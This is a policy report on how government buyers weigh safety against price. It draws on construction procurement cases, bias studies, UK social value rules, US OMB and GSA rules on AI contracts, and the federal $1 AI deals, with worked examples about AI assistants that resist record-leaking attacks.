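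Acea stopped scoring the index after 36 auctions. Its lawyers worried that the scheme violated European Union rules, under which award criteria should concern the bid and not the bidder, and contractors had complained about it. Acea went back to awarding contracts on price but kept the audits, and let inspectors suspend work or block payment when they found major violations. Pass rates stayed high for the rest of the decade, even though safety no longer earned contractors points at award. The threat to payment may not be the only reason, since the firms had already bought better equipment and changed how they managed their sites.

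### How California put a price on days

Safety testing takes time as well as money, and buyers have found time much easier to score. *Project Delivery Directive Number PD-01* describes cost plus time bidding, or A+B, which Caltrans, California's transportation department, has used for decades. Each contractor bids a price (A) and a number of working days (B). Caltrans multiplies the days by a daily "user cost," adds the result to the price, and awards the contract to the bidder with the lowest total.

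Suppose the user cost is $10,000 a day. A contractor that bids $20 million and 200 days has a total of $22 million. A rival that bids $20.5 million and 120 days has a total of $21.7 million, so it wins and receives $20.5 million. It must finish in 120 days or pay a charge for each day it is late.

Lewis and Bajari (2011), in *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives*, compared highway contracts that Caltrans awarded this way between 2003 and 2008 with similar contracts awarded on price alone. Contractors finished the scored projects 30 to 40 percent faster. An earlier version, Bajari and Lewis (2009), *Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives*, reported 79 A+B contracts and 603 standard ones in the districts that used the method regularly. It also found that winning A+B bidders promised to finish in about 60 percent of the time Caltrans engineers had estimated, and nearly always kept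 to the schedule.

Winning bids on the faster projects were 7 to 11 percent higher than on comparable standard contracts, or $1.2 million to $2.1 million more per project, depending on the statistical method. The researchers valued the time commuters saved at more than $6 million per project. They found no significant increase in deductions for contract violations, so contractors don't appear to have gone faster by doing worse work.

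Caltrans tended to choose larger, more urgent projects on busier roads for A+B bidding. The researchers knew the selection rules and had the engineers' cost estimate for every project, which helps make the comparison fair, but the A+B projects could still have differed from the others in ways the records don't show. The estimated value to commuters depends on the assumption that construction slows traffic from 55 to 35 miles an hour.

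The cost of finishing early rose steeply with the number of days saved. According to Bajari and Lewis, saving half as many days would have cost a contractor only about one-fifteenth as much. They concluded that Caltrans should offer smaller rewards for speed on many more projects. The cost of red-teaming could also rise steeply with the number of problems found, because testers probably find the easiest ones in the first few weeks, but nobody has measured this.

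Caltrans made an expensive mistake in some of the first A+B contracts by setting the charge for a late day below the user cost. A contractor gained more in the scoring by promising one day fewer than it would lose by finishing one day late, so contractors bid a single day. An agency that rewards safety could make the same mistake. If the benefits agency gives Birch a $50,000 credit for each leak it promises to avoid, but charges it only $20,000 for each leak above the number it promised, Birch's best bid is to promise no leaks.

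Slower delivery can also cancel out a bidder's lead on safety. In the earlier example with dollar credits for fewer leaks, Birch's adjusted price was $7.2 million and Ash's was $7.5 million. Birch needs five months to deliver and Ash needs three. If the agency also added a charge for each month of waiting, Ash would win whenever the monthly charge exceeded $150,000. The agency could estimate this charge from the caseworker hours the assistant will save, which is easier than estimating the harm from a leak. The risk is that an agency will therefore put a price on delay and leave safety to judgment.

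### Whether seeing the price changes the safety rating

A published formula doesn't help a careful bidder if the evaluators' ratings are biased. In *Cognitive Biases in Government Procurement*, Dekel and Schurr (2014) report a survey and three controlled experiments, which they call the first conducted with procurement officials. Evaluators who saw the prices while rating the quality of competing bids favored the cheaper bidder. The bias disappeared when evaluators learned the prices only after rating quality.

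Evaluators who are biased in this way count price twice. Suppose price is worth 40 points, and an evaluator who knows that Birch costs more than Ash gives Birch one point less for safety than it deserves. Birch's total falls as much as if it had raised its $9.2 million price by about $270,000. A small bias could therefore decide a close competition, although a controlled experiment can't show how often this happens in real awards.

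An agency could apply the remedy by removing prices from the proposals that its safety evaluators read. This would keep prices from influencing their ratings, but the source selection authority would still have to see the prices before choosing.

Officials seem to be less biased when they decide whether a bid qualifies. In later experiments, Dekel and Dotan (*Will Procurement Officials be Biased to Disregard Procurement Rules*, 2018) asked officials whether to accept faulty or questionable bids. A low price did not make them more lenient, although they still showed a bias when scoring competing bids. A pass/fail requirement may therefore secure a minimum standard of safety more reliably than a score. But an agency may fail to enforce the requirement, as the Air Force did with its satellite terminals.

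### What European officials and bidders do with quality

Tukiainen, Blesse and colleagues (2024), in *What are the priorities of bureaucrats?*, surveyed 933 procurement officials, 403 in Finland and 530 in Germany. Each official made six choices, each between two hypothetical purchases that varied at random in price, promised quality, number of bids, past experience with the winner, whether the winner was local, and whether anyone had filed a legal complaint.

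Officials cared most about avoiding a company they had already had a bad experience with. An unexpectedly high price put them off about two-thirds as much. Bad experiences influenced them considerably more than good ones, and high prices more than low ones. When the researchers asked them directly, though, the officials said their top priority was high quality.

If American officials think the same way, a known data leak would hurt an AI vendor more than an excellent red-team report would help it. But the officials in the study made hypothetical choices, and only 7 percent of those invited in Germany completed the survey. The hypothetical purchases also never fell below the quality officials expected, so the study can't show how officials would weigh a bad test result against a high price.

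Bidders don't always respond to a scoring rule as economists predict. *Bidding on price and quality* (Camboni, Corazzini and colleagues, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment comparing auctions in which sellers competed on price or quality alone with auctions that scored both. When both counted, the best seller won less often and the buyer got a worse deal than theory predicts. The experiment was about complexity, and a company with experienced bid staff might cope better. But an agency that scores price, leaks, delivery time and documents in one formula should not assume bidders will find the best combination.

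An older study, *Suppliers' Behavior in Competitive Tendering* (Albano, Dini and Zampino, 2008), examined purchases closer to AI, namely IT services contracts awarded by Italy's central purchasing agency. The scoring rule influenced the mix of price and quality that companies offered much more than the companies' past experience did. This supports the theory that bidders adjust to what the buyer rewards, but the study covered what companies offered, not what they delivered.

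Italy also has an official "legality rating" for companies, run by its competition authority. Iossa and Latour (2025) found that public works contractors with higher ratings had shorter delays and smaller cost overruns. A rating that isn't specific to any contract can therefore help predict how a company will perform. But earning a high rating may not have made those companies better, since well-run firms may be more likely both to earn one and to finish on time.

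Such ratings may also favor big companies. Fazio, Florio and Piga (2025) report in *SMEs Performance in Public Procurement and The Italian Legality Rating* that larger firms are more likely to get high scores, although small firms also benefit significantly from the rating. An agency that gives credit for safety certificates or long system cards could end up rewarding companies for having large compliance departments.

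### A compulsory weight for social value

Under a rule announced in September 2020, the United Kingdom's central government departments had to give at least 10 percent of the total score to "social value," meaning benefits to society beyond the goods or services themselves. The law firm Bevan Brittan lists the original themes as recovery from Covid-19, economic inequality, climate change, equal opportunity and wellbeing. Social value is much harder to measure than helmets or days, and evaluators were to judge each bidder's plans qualitatively.

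Osborne Clarke (2020), another law firm, warned businesses that under the rule they could soon lose a contract because of their social value answers rather than their price or quality. The UK government kept the 10 percent minimum in a later edition, *Taking account of social value in the award of central government contracts*.

No published study appears to show how many awards the rule changed. The government could find out fairly easily, because departments hold the scores. It could remove the social value points from past competitions, give their weight to the other factors, and count how often a different bidder came first. This would show whether the points themselves changed any winners, but not whether the rule led companies to change their prices or decide not to bid.

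Ward Hadaway's *Procurement in a Nutshell* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, called the old system "a tick box exercise." Her remark is weak evidence that the rule changed what companies wrote more than what they did, because she was introducing a replacement and had a reason to criticize the earlier version.

A compulsory weight for social value could have little effect. *Why procurement shouldn’t be based on social value*, a critique by the think tank Restate, reports that price usually received 20 to 30 percent of the marks and quality 60 to 70 percent. In a competition with 30 points for price, scored in proportion to the lowest bid, a 2-point lead on social value would offset a price premium of 7 percent, but there may be no lead if every bidder hires a good writer.

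Some departments instead divide each bidder's price by its quality score and choose the lowest cost per point. The 10 percent minimum then applies only to the quality score. If two bidders have 80 and 82 quality points because of a 2-point difference on social value, the higher-scoring bidder can charge up to 2.5 percent more before its cost per point exceeds the other's.

The UK government responded by giving social value more weight and narrowing what it covers. From January 2027, *The Social Value Model* (2026) requires a weight of at least 10 percent for contracts worth £1 million or more, and at least 20 percent from £5 million. It reduces the themes to jobs and skills, with six criteria, such as fair pay and training. Larger contracts must include at least one published performance indicator for social value, and departments may consider poor results when deciding whether to exclude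 a supplier from future competitions.

These changes make the promises easier to check, because a department can count apprentices but would struggle to measure a company's contribution to wellbeing. The higher weight is more controversial. Restate argues that companies add the cost of social value to their bids, so taxpayers pay for it. It offers no figures, and the evidence from elsewhere is mixed, since prices rose in California but barely moved at Acea. Totis Kotsonis, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *UK looks to government procurement to bolster local jobs and skills* (2026), objects that departments apparently can't choose a lower weight, even though 20 percent may not suit every contract.

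A compulsory 10 percent weight for "responsible AI" could turn out the same way if every vendor submitted a polished statement of its principles. A smaller weight on a test the agency ran itself could have more effect.

### What the successful schemes had in common

Acea and Caltrans both changed their contractors' behavior, but there is no good evidence that the UK did. The cases differ in several notable ways, though three cases can't prove which conditions matter.

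| Condition | Acea's safety audits | California's A+B contracts | UK social value, 2020 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidders could calculate what an improvement was worth | Yes | Yes | Only roughly, because evaluators judged the answers qualitatively |
| What the buyer scored | Past results, from the buyer's own inspections | A promise that the buyer could check by counting days | Promises about many kinds of benefit |
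| What a poor result cost the supplier | A lower score in later auctions | A charge for each late day | Depended on the contract |

**Known scoring.** An AI buyer could meet this condition fairly easily. The benefits agency could publish its dollar credit for each avoided leak and show vendors worked examples, as Acea did at its meetings. Early notice would also help. Acea's contractors had more than two years between the announcement and the first scored auction, and they used the time to improve. A vendor that first learns of a safety test from a request for proposals may have only weeks, enough time to describe its existing precautions but perhaps not to add new ones.

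**Independent inspection.** This condition is harder to meet, although an AI assistant is in some ways easier to inspect than a building site because the agency can send it attack prompts at any hour, without warning or travel. But Acea's engineers knew what a safe site looked like and could list 136 signs of one. An agency would need people who could write a comparable list for an AI assistant and update it as attackers changed their methods. It would also need a contract that allowed unannounced tests, including after each model update. Red-team reports that vendors commission themselves don't count as independent inspection.

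**Repeated purchases.** Acea awarded about 43 grid contracts a year to a fairly small group of firms, so a firm with a bad audit in March could lose a contract in June. The benefits agency will probably buy one assistant and keep it for years. The government as a whole buys often enough that agencies could recreate Acea's incentive by sharing audit results and counting them as past performance. But the results would go out of date quickly, because an AI vendor may replace its model more than once in the 12 months that Acea's index covered.

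The contractors in Italy and California managed their own crews and could fix most problems themselves, but Ash and Birch can't retrain the model they rent. Acea was the largest buyer in its market, so local firms had good reason to do what it asked. A single agency seldom has that much influence over an AI developer.

Acea's contracts had always included penalties for poor work, but the company never enforced them because Italian courts were too slow. Contractors changed only when their next contract was at stake, and later Acea could also stop their payments. The benefits agency would similarly need a remedy it could use without a lawsuit, such as withholding part of the monthly fee until the vendor fixes a leak and passes a new test.

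The agency could come closest to Acea's arrangement by giving Ash, Birch and Cedar places on a shared contract and making them compete for a new batch of cases every few months. It would test all three assistants continually and count the latest results in each competition, so a vendor that neglected safety would lose work within months. Connecting three assistants to the agency's records instead of one would cost more and give an attacker three systems to target.

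## What AI solicitations and contract rules ask for

Federal rules require a good deal of AI testing, but most of it is not part of the competition between bidders. An agency can make a safety requirement a condition of eligibility, a scored evaluation factor, a contract term, or a check on the system once it is in use. Only a scored factor gives bidders credit for exceeding the minimum. None of the main rules, which are three OMB memoranda and a GSA contract clause, requires agencies to score safety.

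### Testing the offers

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), usually called M-25-22, applies to most federal AI purchases solicited on or after September 30, 2025. It exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems, and common commercial products in which AI is a minor feature, such as a word processor that suggests text. When agencies evaluate proposals, they must test the offered systems "to the greatest extent practicable" to learn what those systems can and can't do. OMB suggests they consider building a test environment on their own networks.

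This duty helps a company like Birch, whose advantage shows up in a test. But OMB does not tell agencies how to use the results. The benefits agency could award points for them, treat them as pass or fail, or note each system's limits in the file. The results can affect the award only if they fall under a published factor. The word "practicable" also gives agencies discretion, so one with twelve bidders and two qualified testers might test only the finalists.

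The only evaluation criteria that OMB suggests in M-25-22 are meant to keep the agency from depending on one vendor. They include standard software interfaces, open-source licenses and transparent pricing. The list also includes documentation of "testing scripts and protocols", but its purpose is to help a new vendor take over the system. An agency that copied this list into its solicitation could give Cedar credit for publishing its prices but none for its red-team reports.

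M-25-22 also exempts AI that a contractor chooses to use in its own work when the contract doesn't require it. This exemption appears to cover Reston Consulting Group's use of Gemini, which helped it win NOAA's help desk contract. An agency can therefore give a bidder credit for using AI without having to test that AI. OMB tells agencies only to be aware of the risks and to decide whether bidders should disclose such use.

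### Testing after the award

On the same day, OMB issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, which sets rules for how agencies use AI. The strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect such things as a person's privacy, health or access to government services. A system can qualify even if a human makes the final decision. The benefits agency's assistant would be high-impact if caseworkers decided claims mainly from its summaries, but it might not be if they read the full file and used the assistant only to draft letters.

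An agency must test a high-impact system before deploying it and write an impact assessment. An independent reviewer inside the agency comments on the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators, maintain human oversight, and, when appropriate, let people appeal decisions that hurt them. An agency that can't inspect the model may test it by sending it queries or by giving the vendor test data and collecting the results. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply.

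These duties fall on the agency, which must test before deployment, not before award. The benefits agency could choose Ash in May, test its assistant thoroughly in July, and find a serious leak only after Birch had lost. A careful official would consider this risk before award, because a failed test could delay the project by months. OMB encourages this in M-25-22, under which agencies should review proposals before selection for problems complying with M-25-21. If the solicitation has a suitable evaluation factor, the official could cite Birch's lower risk of failing as a reason to pay its higher price.

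An agency's chief AI officer may also waive a required practice, including testing, if following it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and review it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them and the agency follows the practices where it can. A vendor that spent heavily to satisfy M-25-21 would gain little if the agency then waived the requirement for a cheaper rival.

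Under M-25-22, contracts must also let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. For its independent evaluations, the agency must use data that it defines, that the vendor cannot access, and that resembles real use as closely as possible. The agency may let the vendor do the testing instead, but must monitor it closely and get results detailed enough to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

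OMB's secrecy rule covers testing under the contract but not the test that compares bidders. The benefits agency would be wise to apply it to both, since a bidder that knew the 1,000 attack prompts could block those prompts and few others. A vendor that hosts its own assistant can also record every prompt the agency sends, so the agency would need to use new prompts for each round or run the assistants on its own network.

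### Documents that every bidder supplies

The third memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025), applies to large language models (LLMs), which generate text in response to prompts. It implements a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Agencies must obtain enough information to determine whether a model is truthful and ideologically neutral. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

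Every solicitation for an LLM must ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report bad output, and a model, system or data card. Each is a pass/fail requirement, because a vendor either supplies the item or doesn't.

An agency that wants more assurance may ask for additional information, such as bias test results or the vendor's use of red-teaming. It may also ask what a vendor has added to another company's model, including filters and instructions. Asking about additions would help Birch, whose additions account for its better test result. The red-teaming item is less useful to Birch because it concerns biased output, not attempts to extract private records.

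Neither list includes interpretability. OMB also advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine a model's answers. This protects trade secrets, but an agency usually couldn't repeat Cedar's interpretability study to check it. The nearest idea in the memoranda is "explainability," which M-25-22 defines as an agency's ability to provide evidence or reasons for a system's output. Clear documentation largely meets that definition, even if nobody has studied how the model works internally.

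Hickok (2026) criticized M-26-04 in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism is more serious for source selection. Acea, the Italian utility, sent its own engineers to inspect its contractors, while an agency that relies on M-26-04's documents mostly sees what the vendor chose to report. Agencies have some protection against false reports. OMB tells them to identify the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. Materiality also matters under the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue contractors that lie to get paid.

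Under a footnote in M-26-04, agencies may use these disclosures more broadly in evaluating offers if their solicitations include relevant evaluation factors. OMB therefore permits agencies to reward good safety evidence but does not require them to. Neither M-26-04 nor M-25-22 requires agencies to report which factors they chose, so the memoranda will not produce a count of how often offerors earned points for safety.

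### How a solicitation could score the evidence

The benefits agency could use OMB's permission by writing a factor like this:

> To evaluate safety and security, we will assess how well each assistant prevents claimants from seeing one another's records. We will send every assistant the same 1,000 undisclosed attack prompts. An assistant that withstands fewer than 950 is ineligible. We will give increasing credit for results above 950, up to 990. We will also consider outside red-team reports on the finished assistant, including any attacks that still work. System cards are required but earn no credit.

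The factor has a pass/fail minimum of 950 and a scored range above it, much like the threshold and objective in Value Adjusted Total Evaluated Price.

The phrase "finished assistant" gives evidence about the product more weight than evidence about the underlying model. Cedar's interpretability study would earn credit only if it improved the test result. Some agencies might regret that, and they could add a sentence inviting "other evidence that the assistant will resist new kinds of attack."

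The agency would put other demands in the contract rather than in the factor. For instance, Birch might promise to repeat the test after every model update. Birch gets no credit for that promise if the agency requires it from every bidder. If the agency scores the promise instead, it has to decide how much the promise is worth before any bidder has carried it out.

### The General Services Administration's clause

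Many other agencies order from contracts that GSA runs, so a clause in those contracts can reach much of the government. The AI clause went from a first draft in January 2026 to an informal draft in March and a formal proposal on June 17, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). GSA then issued the final text in memo RGO-2026-01, as a class deviation from its own acquisition regulation. The clause took effect on October 19, before any formal rulemaking. GSA's buyers must follow such deviations instead of the codified text, according to an earlier version of the memo (GSA, 2026).

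According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent or another product in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data. GSA planned to add it to its Federal Supply Schedules in November 2026. The clause would cover the benefits agency's assistant if the agency ordered it through one of those contracts. If the agency ran its own competition, the OMB memoranda would apply, but GSA's clause would not apply automatically.

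*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the policy's main safety terms. The government may run automated assessments of the model for "bias, truthfulness, safety," unsolicited ideological content and other factors it chooses, and it may suspend use of the model at any time. The contractor must report, within seven calendar days, a material change that materially weakens safety guardrails, increases biased output or makes answers less truthful.

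The contractor is the first to judge whether a change is material. Suppose a model update raises Birch's leaks from 10 to 25 per thousand attacks. Birch could report this as a serious decline, or reason that 25 is still well within the agency's limit of 50. The agency could settle this in its own contract by requiring a report whenever leaks rise by more than five per thousand. The seven days also seem to start when the change is made, so claimants could be exposed before the agency knew. In M-25-22, OMB suggests that agencies consider requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI features.

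Birch rents its model, so it may also be unaware that the developer has changed it. The clause partly deals with this by binding subcontractors that develop, deploy or operate an LLM handling government data. Cedar built its own model, so it wouldn't have to rely on another company for this information.

### Why duties that bind every winner rarely change who wins

The table sorts the main safety demands by where they act.

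| Safety demand | Rule | Where it acts | Can a bidder earn credit for exceeding it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply a model, system or data card and three other items | OMB, M-26-04 | Gate | Only if the agency adds a scored factor |
| Test the offered systems where practicable | OMB, M-25-22 | Evaluation of offers | Only if the results fall under a scored factor |
| Let the agency test regularly with its own data | OMB, M-25-22 | Contract term, then monitoring | No |
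| Test high-impact AI before using it | OMB, M-25-21 | After award, before use | No |
| Report weakened guardrails within seven days | GSA clause | Monitoring | No |
| Accept suspension at any time | GSA clause | Contract term | No |

A contract duty that applies to every bidder does not help the government choose between them. If Ash, Birch and Cedar must all report weakened guardrails within seven days, none of them gains an advantage by agreeing to do so. The duty may still make the government safer, because it binds the winner even when the competition is decided entirely on price.

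But the duty can cost some bidders more than others. Suppose Birch already monitors its assistant and would spend $200,000 to comply, while Ash would have to set up monitoring for $500,000. If each adds this to its price, Birch's bid rises to $9.4 million and Ash's to $8.5 million. With 40 points for price, Birch would then need a safety lead of 3.8 points instead of 5.2 to beat Ash. A requirement that applies to every bidder can help a careful company by raising its rivals' costs more than its own, even if evaluators don't score compliance.

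Payments during the contract could have a similar effect. OMB says in M-25-22 that agencies can use incentives to improve an AI system's performance. Suppose the benefits agency promised a $20,000 bonus for each leak fewer than 50 per thousand. Birch would expect $800,000 and Ash $200,000. If they lowered their bids by those amounts, to $8.4 million and $7.8 million, Birch would need only a 2.9-point lead on safety. This would work only if the agency left the expected bonuses out of its price comparison.

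A suspension could also count against a vendor in later competitions if the agency recorded it as poor past performance. But an agency that resumed use after a week might not record the suspension.

### Industry's objections and GSA's changes

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the draft circulated in March, would have put the clause in every solicitation and contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities." The draft already allowed the government to test for bias, truthfulness and safety. The government could keep its testing methods secret and could suspend a system or terminate the contract for cause, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026).

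The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell commercial products to the government, objected in its *Comments on Terms for AI* (2026) that burdensome terms could drive companies out of the federal market and leave the government less secure. GSA narrowed the clause in June to LLMs that process government data, with an exception for products in which the LLM is incidental. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* notes that the June version also softened a sourcing rule into a duty to "maximize" the use of American LLMs.

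GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports the main complaints. The table lists them next to the final clause.

| Objection to the drafts | What the final clause provides |
|---|---|
| Broad wording could discourage contractors from using AI at all | It applies when the government is buying AI, and generally not to tools that contractors use internally |
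| Publishers of open models have no relationship with the government and can't accept its terms (Nvidia) | It binds subcontractors only if they handle government data |
| A platform company can't answer for models it doesn't control (Palantir) | The main contractor remains responsible and must use "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors |
| "Unbiased AI principles" is too vague | Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity, but the government may still test for ideological content |

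GSA also capped a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after a for-cause termination at 25 percent of the affected order. But it broadened the government's power to suspend a model. The June draft allowed suspension until the contractor had fixed performance problems, while the final clause allows it at any time.

Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the proposal. It argued that GSA lacked authority to issue a governmentwide rule and that the terms were incompatible with normal commercial practice. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement also raised the conflict with commercial practice in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). In the reported comments, companies objected mainly to the neutrality rules, the treatment of government data, and responsibility for other companies' models. They criticized safety testing much less.

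These companies have an interest in lighter terms, and the reported comments include no figures on how many firms would leave. The risk is still serious, because if the clause left only one bidder, no safety factor could affect the result. Some companies also warned that they might seek federal work outside GSA's contracts, where an agency would have to write its own safety terms.

The final clause drew warmer reactions, which *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) collected. The title quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, on the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles." The Center for Democracy & Technology called the clause a significant improvement. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. A vendor preparing for GSA's tests similarly can't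 tell how to divide its effort between neutrality and preventing leaks.

### When security became a gate

Federal buyers already treat two kinds of security evidence as pass/fail requirements. OMB created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to repeat the security review of the same cloud service. An independent assessor checks the service against a list of controls, with more controls for more sensitive data. Once one agency has authorized the service, others can reuse the assessment, and a 2022 law requires them to presume the assessment is adequate.

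Reusing one assessment in many bids makes good evidence cheaper for a vendor, because no single contract has to cover the cost. It also lets agencies without security specialists benefit from other people's work. Birch's red-team report on its AI assistant would be worth more if other agencies had to accept it too, although the assistant was built for one agency.

FedRAMP authorization has often taken many months, delaying new products, and cost vendors hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Large companies can afford this more easily than small ones, which has reduced the variety of products available. In 2025 GSA introduced a faster process called FedRAMP 20x, which relies more on automated checks, and FedRAMP began giving priority to AI assistants.

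FedRAMP mostly concerns the security of the service around a model, such as who can log in, how the vendor encrypts data and how it responds to a breach. Ash and Birch could run their assistants in the same authorized cloud and present the same authorization, even though Ash's assistant leaks records four times as often as Birch's when an attacker tricks it. An agency that treated FedRAMP as proof of AI safety would miss this difference.

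The Defense Department already required contractors that handled sensitive unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements, but it largely took their word that they did. It created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to address this problem by making an assessment a condition of award. The department began adding CMMC to contracts in November 2025, at first relying mostly on companies' self-assessments, and scheduled wider use of outside certification from November 2026.

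CMMC shows how a pass/fail requirement discards information. Assessors score a company out of 110, but contracting officers check only whether it has the required status. A company with 88 points can receive a conditional status if its unmet requirements are minor enough, and must then fix them within 180 days. In a competition that requires this status, it is as eligible as a company with 110 points. The department could score the difference, just as the benefits agency could score results above 950, but CMMC does not require it to.

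The gate gives companies a much stronger reason to reach the minimum than a few points would. A contractor that fails can lose every defense contract that requires the certification, so it may make investments that no single agency's credit would repay. For an AI developer, the threat of losing the whole federal market could justify the $5 million round of safety training that one agency's $500,000 credit could not. After passing, the developer would have no further reason to improve unless some buyers also scored the results.

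A fixed compliance cost also takes up a larger share of a small contract. The department estimated that an outside CMMC assessment would cost a small company roughly $105,000 over three years, not counting the cost of meeting the requirements. That is about 1.3 percent of an $8 million contract but 21 percent of a $500,000 one. A company with many contracts can spread the cost across them, but a newcomer has to recover it from the first contract it wins.

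An equivalent gate for AI would need an agreed list of requirements and a way to check them. CMMC built on security controls that specialists had refined for years, and an assessor can inspect most of them, for example by checking whether a company restricts access to its files. M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact AI but sets no common pass mark. The validity period would also have to be shorter for a leak score than for an outside CMMC certification, which lasts three years with a yearly statement that the company still complies.

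## What reported AI deals show

The best-known federal AI deals since 2025 did not go through ordinary source selection. GSA negotiated governmentwide prices with AI companies one at a time, and the Defense Department signed prototype agreements with four companies, each with the same maximum value. The government doesn't appear to have published a comparison of offers for either set of deals, so outsiders can't check how officials weighed safety against price. But official records and news reports show some of what officials knew about safety and what they did about it.

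### ChatGPT and Claude for a dollar

In April 2025 GSA launched OneGov, a strategy of negotiating common technology purchases for the whole government. OpenAI was the first AI company to sign. On August 6, GSA (2025) announced that each agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. Anthropic offered its Claude models at the same price six days later, and Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, then offered lower prices.

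These prices were far below what other customers paid. Commercial AI platforms typically cost $20 to $35 per user per month, according to a rival vendor's protest that Bell summarizes in *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals*. At $20, an agency with 10,000 users would pay $2.4 million a year.

By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had replaced their first offers with discounts on usage, which they measure in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The later prices in this table come from GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list dated November 25, 2026. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, GSA's new term for AI.)

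| Product | First OneGov price | Price in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency for a year | 50 percent off tokens until December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per agency for up to a year | 40 percent off tokens until January 2029 |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| Grok | $0.42 per agency for 18 months | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |

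GSA did not hold a competition to choose these products. It already had a Federal Supply Schedule contract with Carahsoft, a reseller of products from more than 300 companies. According to GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), GSA added Claude to that contract in July 2025 and then changed the price list to offer Claude for $1.

GSA published its criteria for such offers in its *End of Year OneGov Update* (2025), several months after the first AI deals. An offer should cover a widely used product, be open to every agency, match or beat all current discounts, promise clear savings, and last until at least September 30, 2027. GSA prefers to deal directly with the product's maker, and it checks how well the vendor meets federal cybersecurity and compliance standards. The criteria do not include red-teaming or any other test of a model's behavior.

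The criteria also don't involve ranking vendors' products against each other. GSA accepted ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Because accepting one product didn't require rejecting another, a company with better safety evidence could not take business from a rival at this stage.

### What GSA tested

GSA was testing models at the time, its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told FedScoop in August 2025 (*Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*). Testers measured how well leading models withstood attacks and whether they would produce hate speech. They planned to run Grok without a system prompt (the standing instructions that shape a model's behavior), then with a normal one, and then with a hostile one. GSA approved "families" of models that passed its tests, and a safety board would consider whether a family met its standards.

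Whitman was describing a pass-or-fail requirement, which seems to have applied to USAi, the platform for trying out AI models that GSA launched that month. It is unclear whether a model also had to pass before it received a OneGov price. When GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its schedules, it said it was focusing on models that prioritize truthfulness, accuracy, transparency and freedom from ideological bias, but it gave no scores. Its announcement of the $1 price for Claude didn't include any either.

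Some of the security review came after the deals. GSA said Claude for Government already supported work at the "High" level of FedRAMP. ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini for Government received "Low" authorizations only in early 2026, according to FedScoop's *GSA's OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*. The low prices may have been partly a way to speed up that review, since sources told FedScoop that the deals seemed designed to push agencies to authorize the products faster (*Grok for Government appears stalled for now*).

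### The Ask Sage protest

Ask Sage, a small company that sells AI software to the government, protested the Claude deal to GAO three days after GSA announced it. It also protested the OpenAI deal, and Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025) reported that it protested the Google deal too. Ask Sage argued that a $1 price for unlimited use was inconsistent with commercial practice, would lock agencies into one vendor, and would discourage later competition. It also argued that the products did not meet federal security requirements. Ask Sage had an interest in the outcome, since it would struggle to sell against a $1 product.

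On December 18, 2025, GAO dismissed the Claude protest without deciding whether its claims were true. GSA had modified an existing contract, and GAO doesn't normally review modifications, which it treats as contract administration. GAO makes an exception when a modification goes beyond the scope of the original contract, but only an actual or prospective bidder for that contract can invoke it. Ask Sage sold its products through Carahsoft, so GAO classed it as a supplier rather than a bidder. GAO dismissed the OpenAI protest the same day.

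The decision leaves many AI companies with no way to challenge this kind of deal at GAO. Suppose Ash and Birch both sell their assistants through one reseller, and GSA modifies the reseller's contract to cut the price of Ash's assistant to $1. Birch couldn't protest to GAO, even if Ash's assistant leaked four times as many records as Birch's. GSA also wouldn't have to write the comparison that GAO requires when an official pays a premium after a competition.

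### Why a near-zero price leaves nothing to trade

The most expensive of the four products cost 58 cents more per agency than the cheapest. Almost any safety advantage would be worth 58 cents, so an official using a tradeoff to choose one product could have ignored price and picked the safest.

The earlier scoring formula, with 40 points for price and 15 for safety, would have given the opposite result. The 42-cent product would get 40 price points and a $1 product would get 16.8. The $1 product would have to make up 23.2 points on quality, which is more than the 15 available for safety. Neither approach makes much sense when prices are unrelated to the cost of the service.

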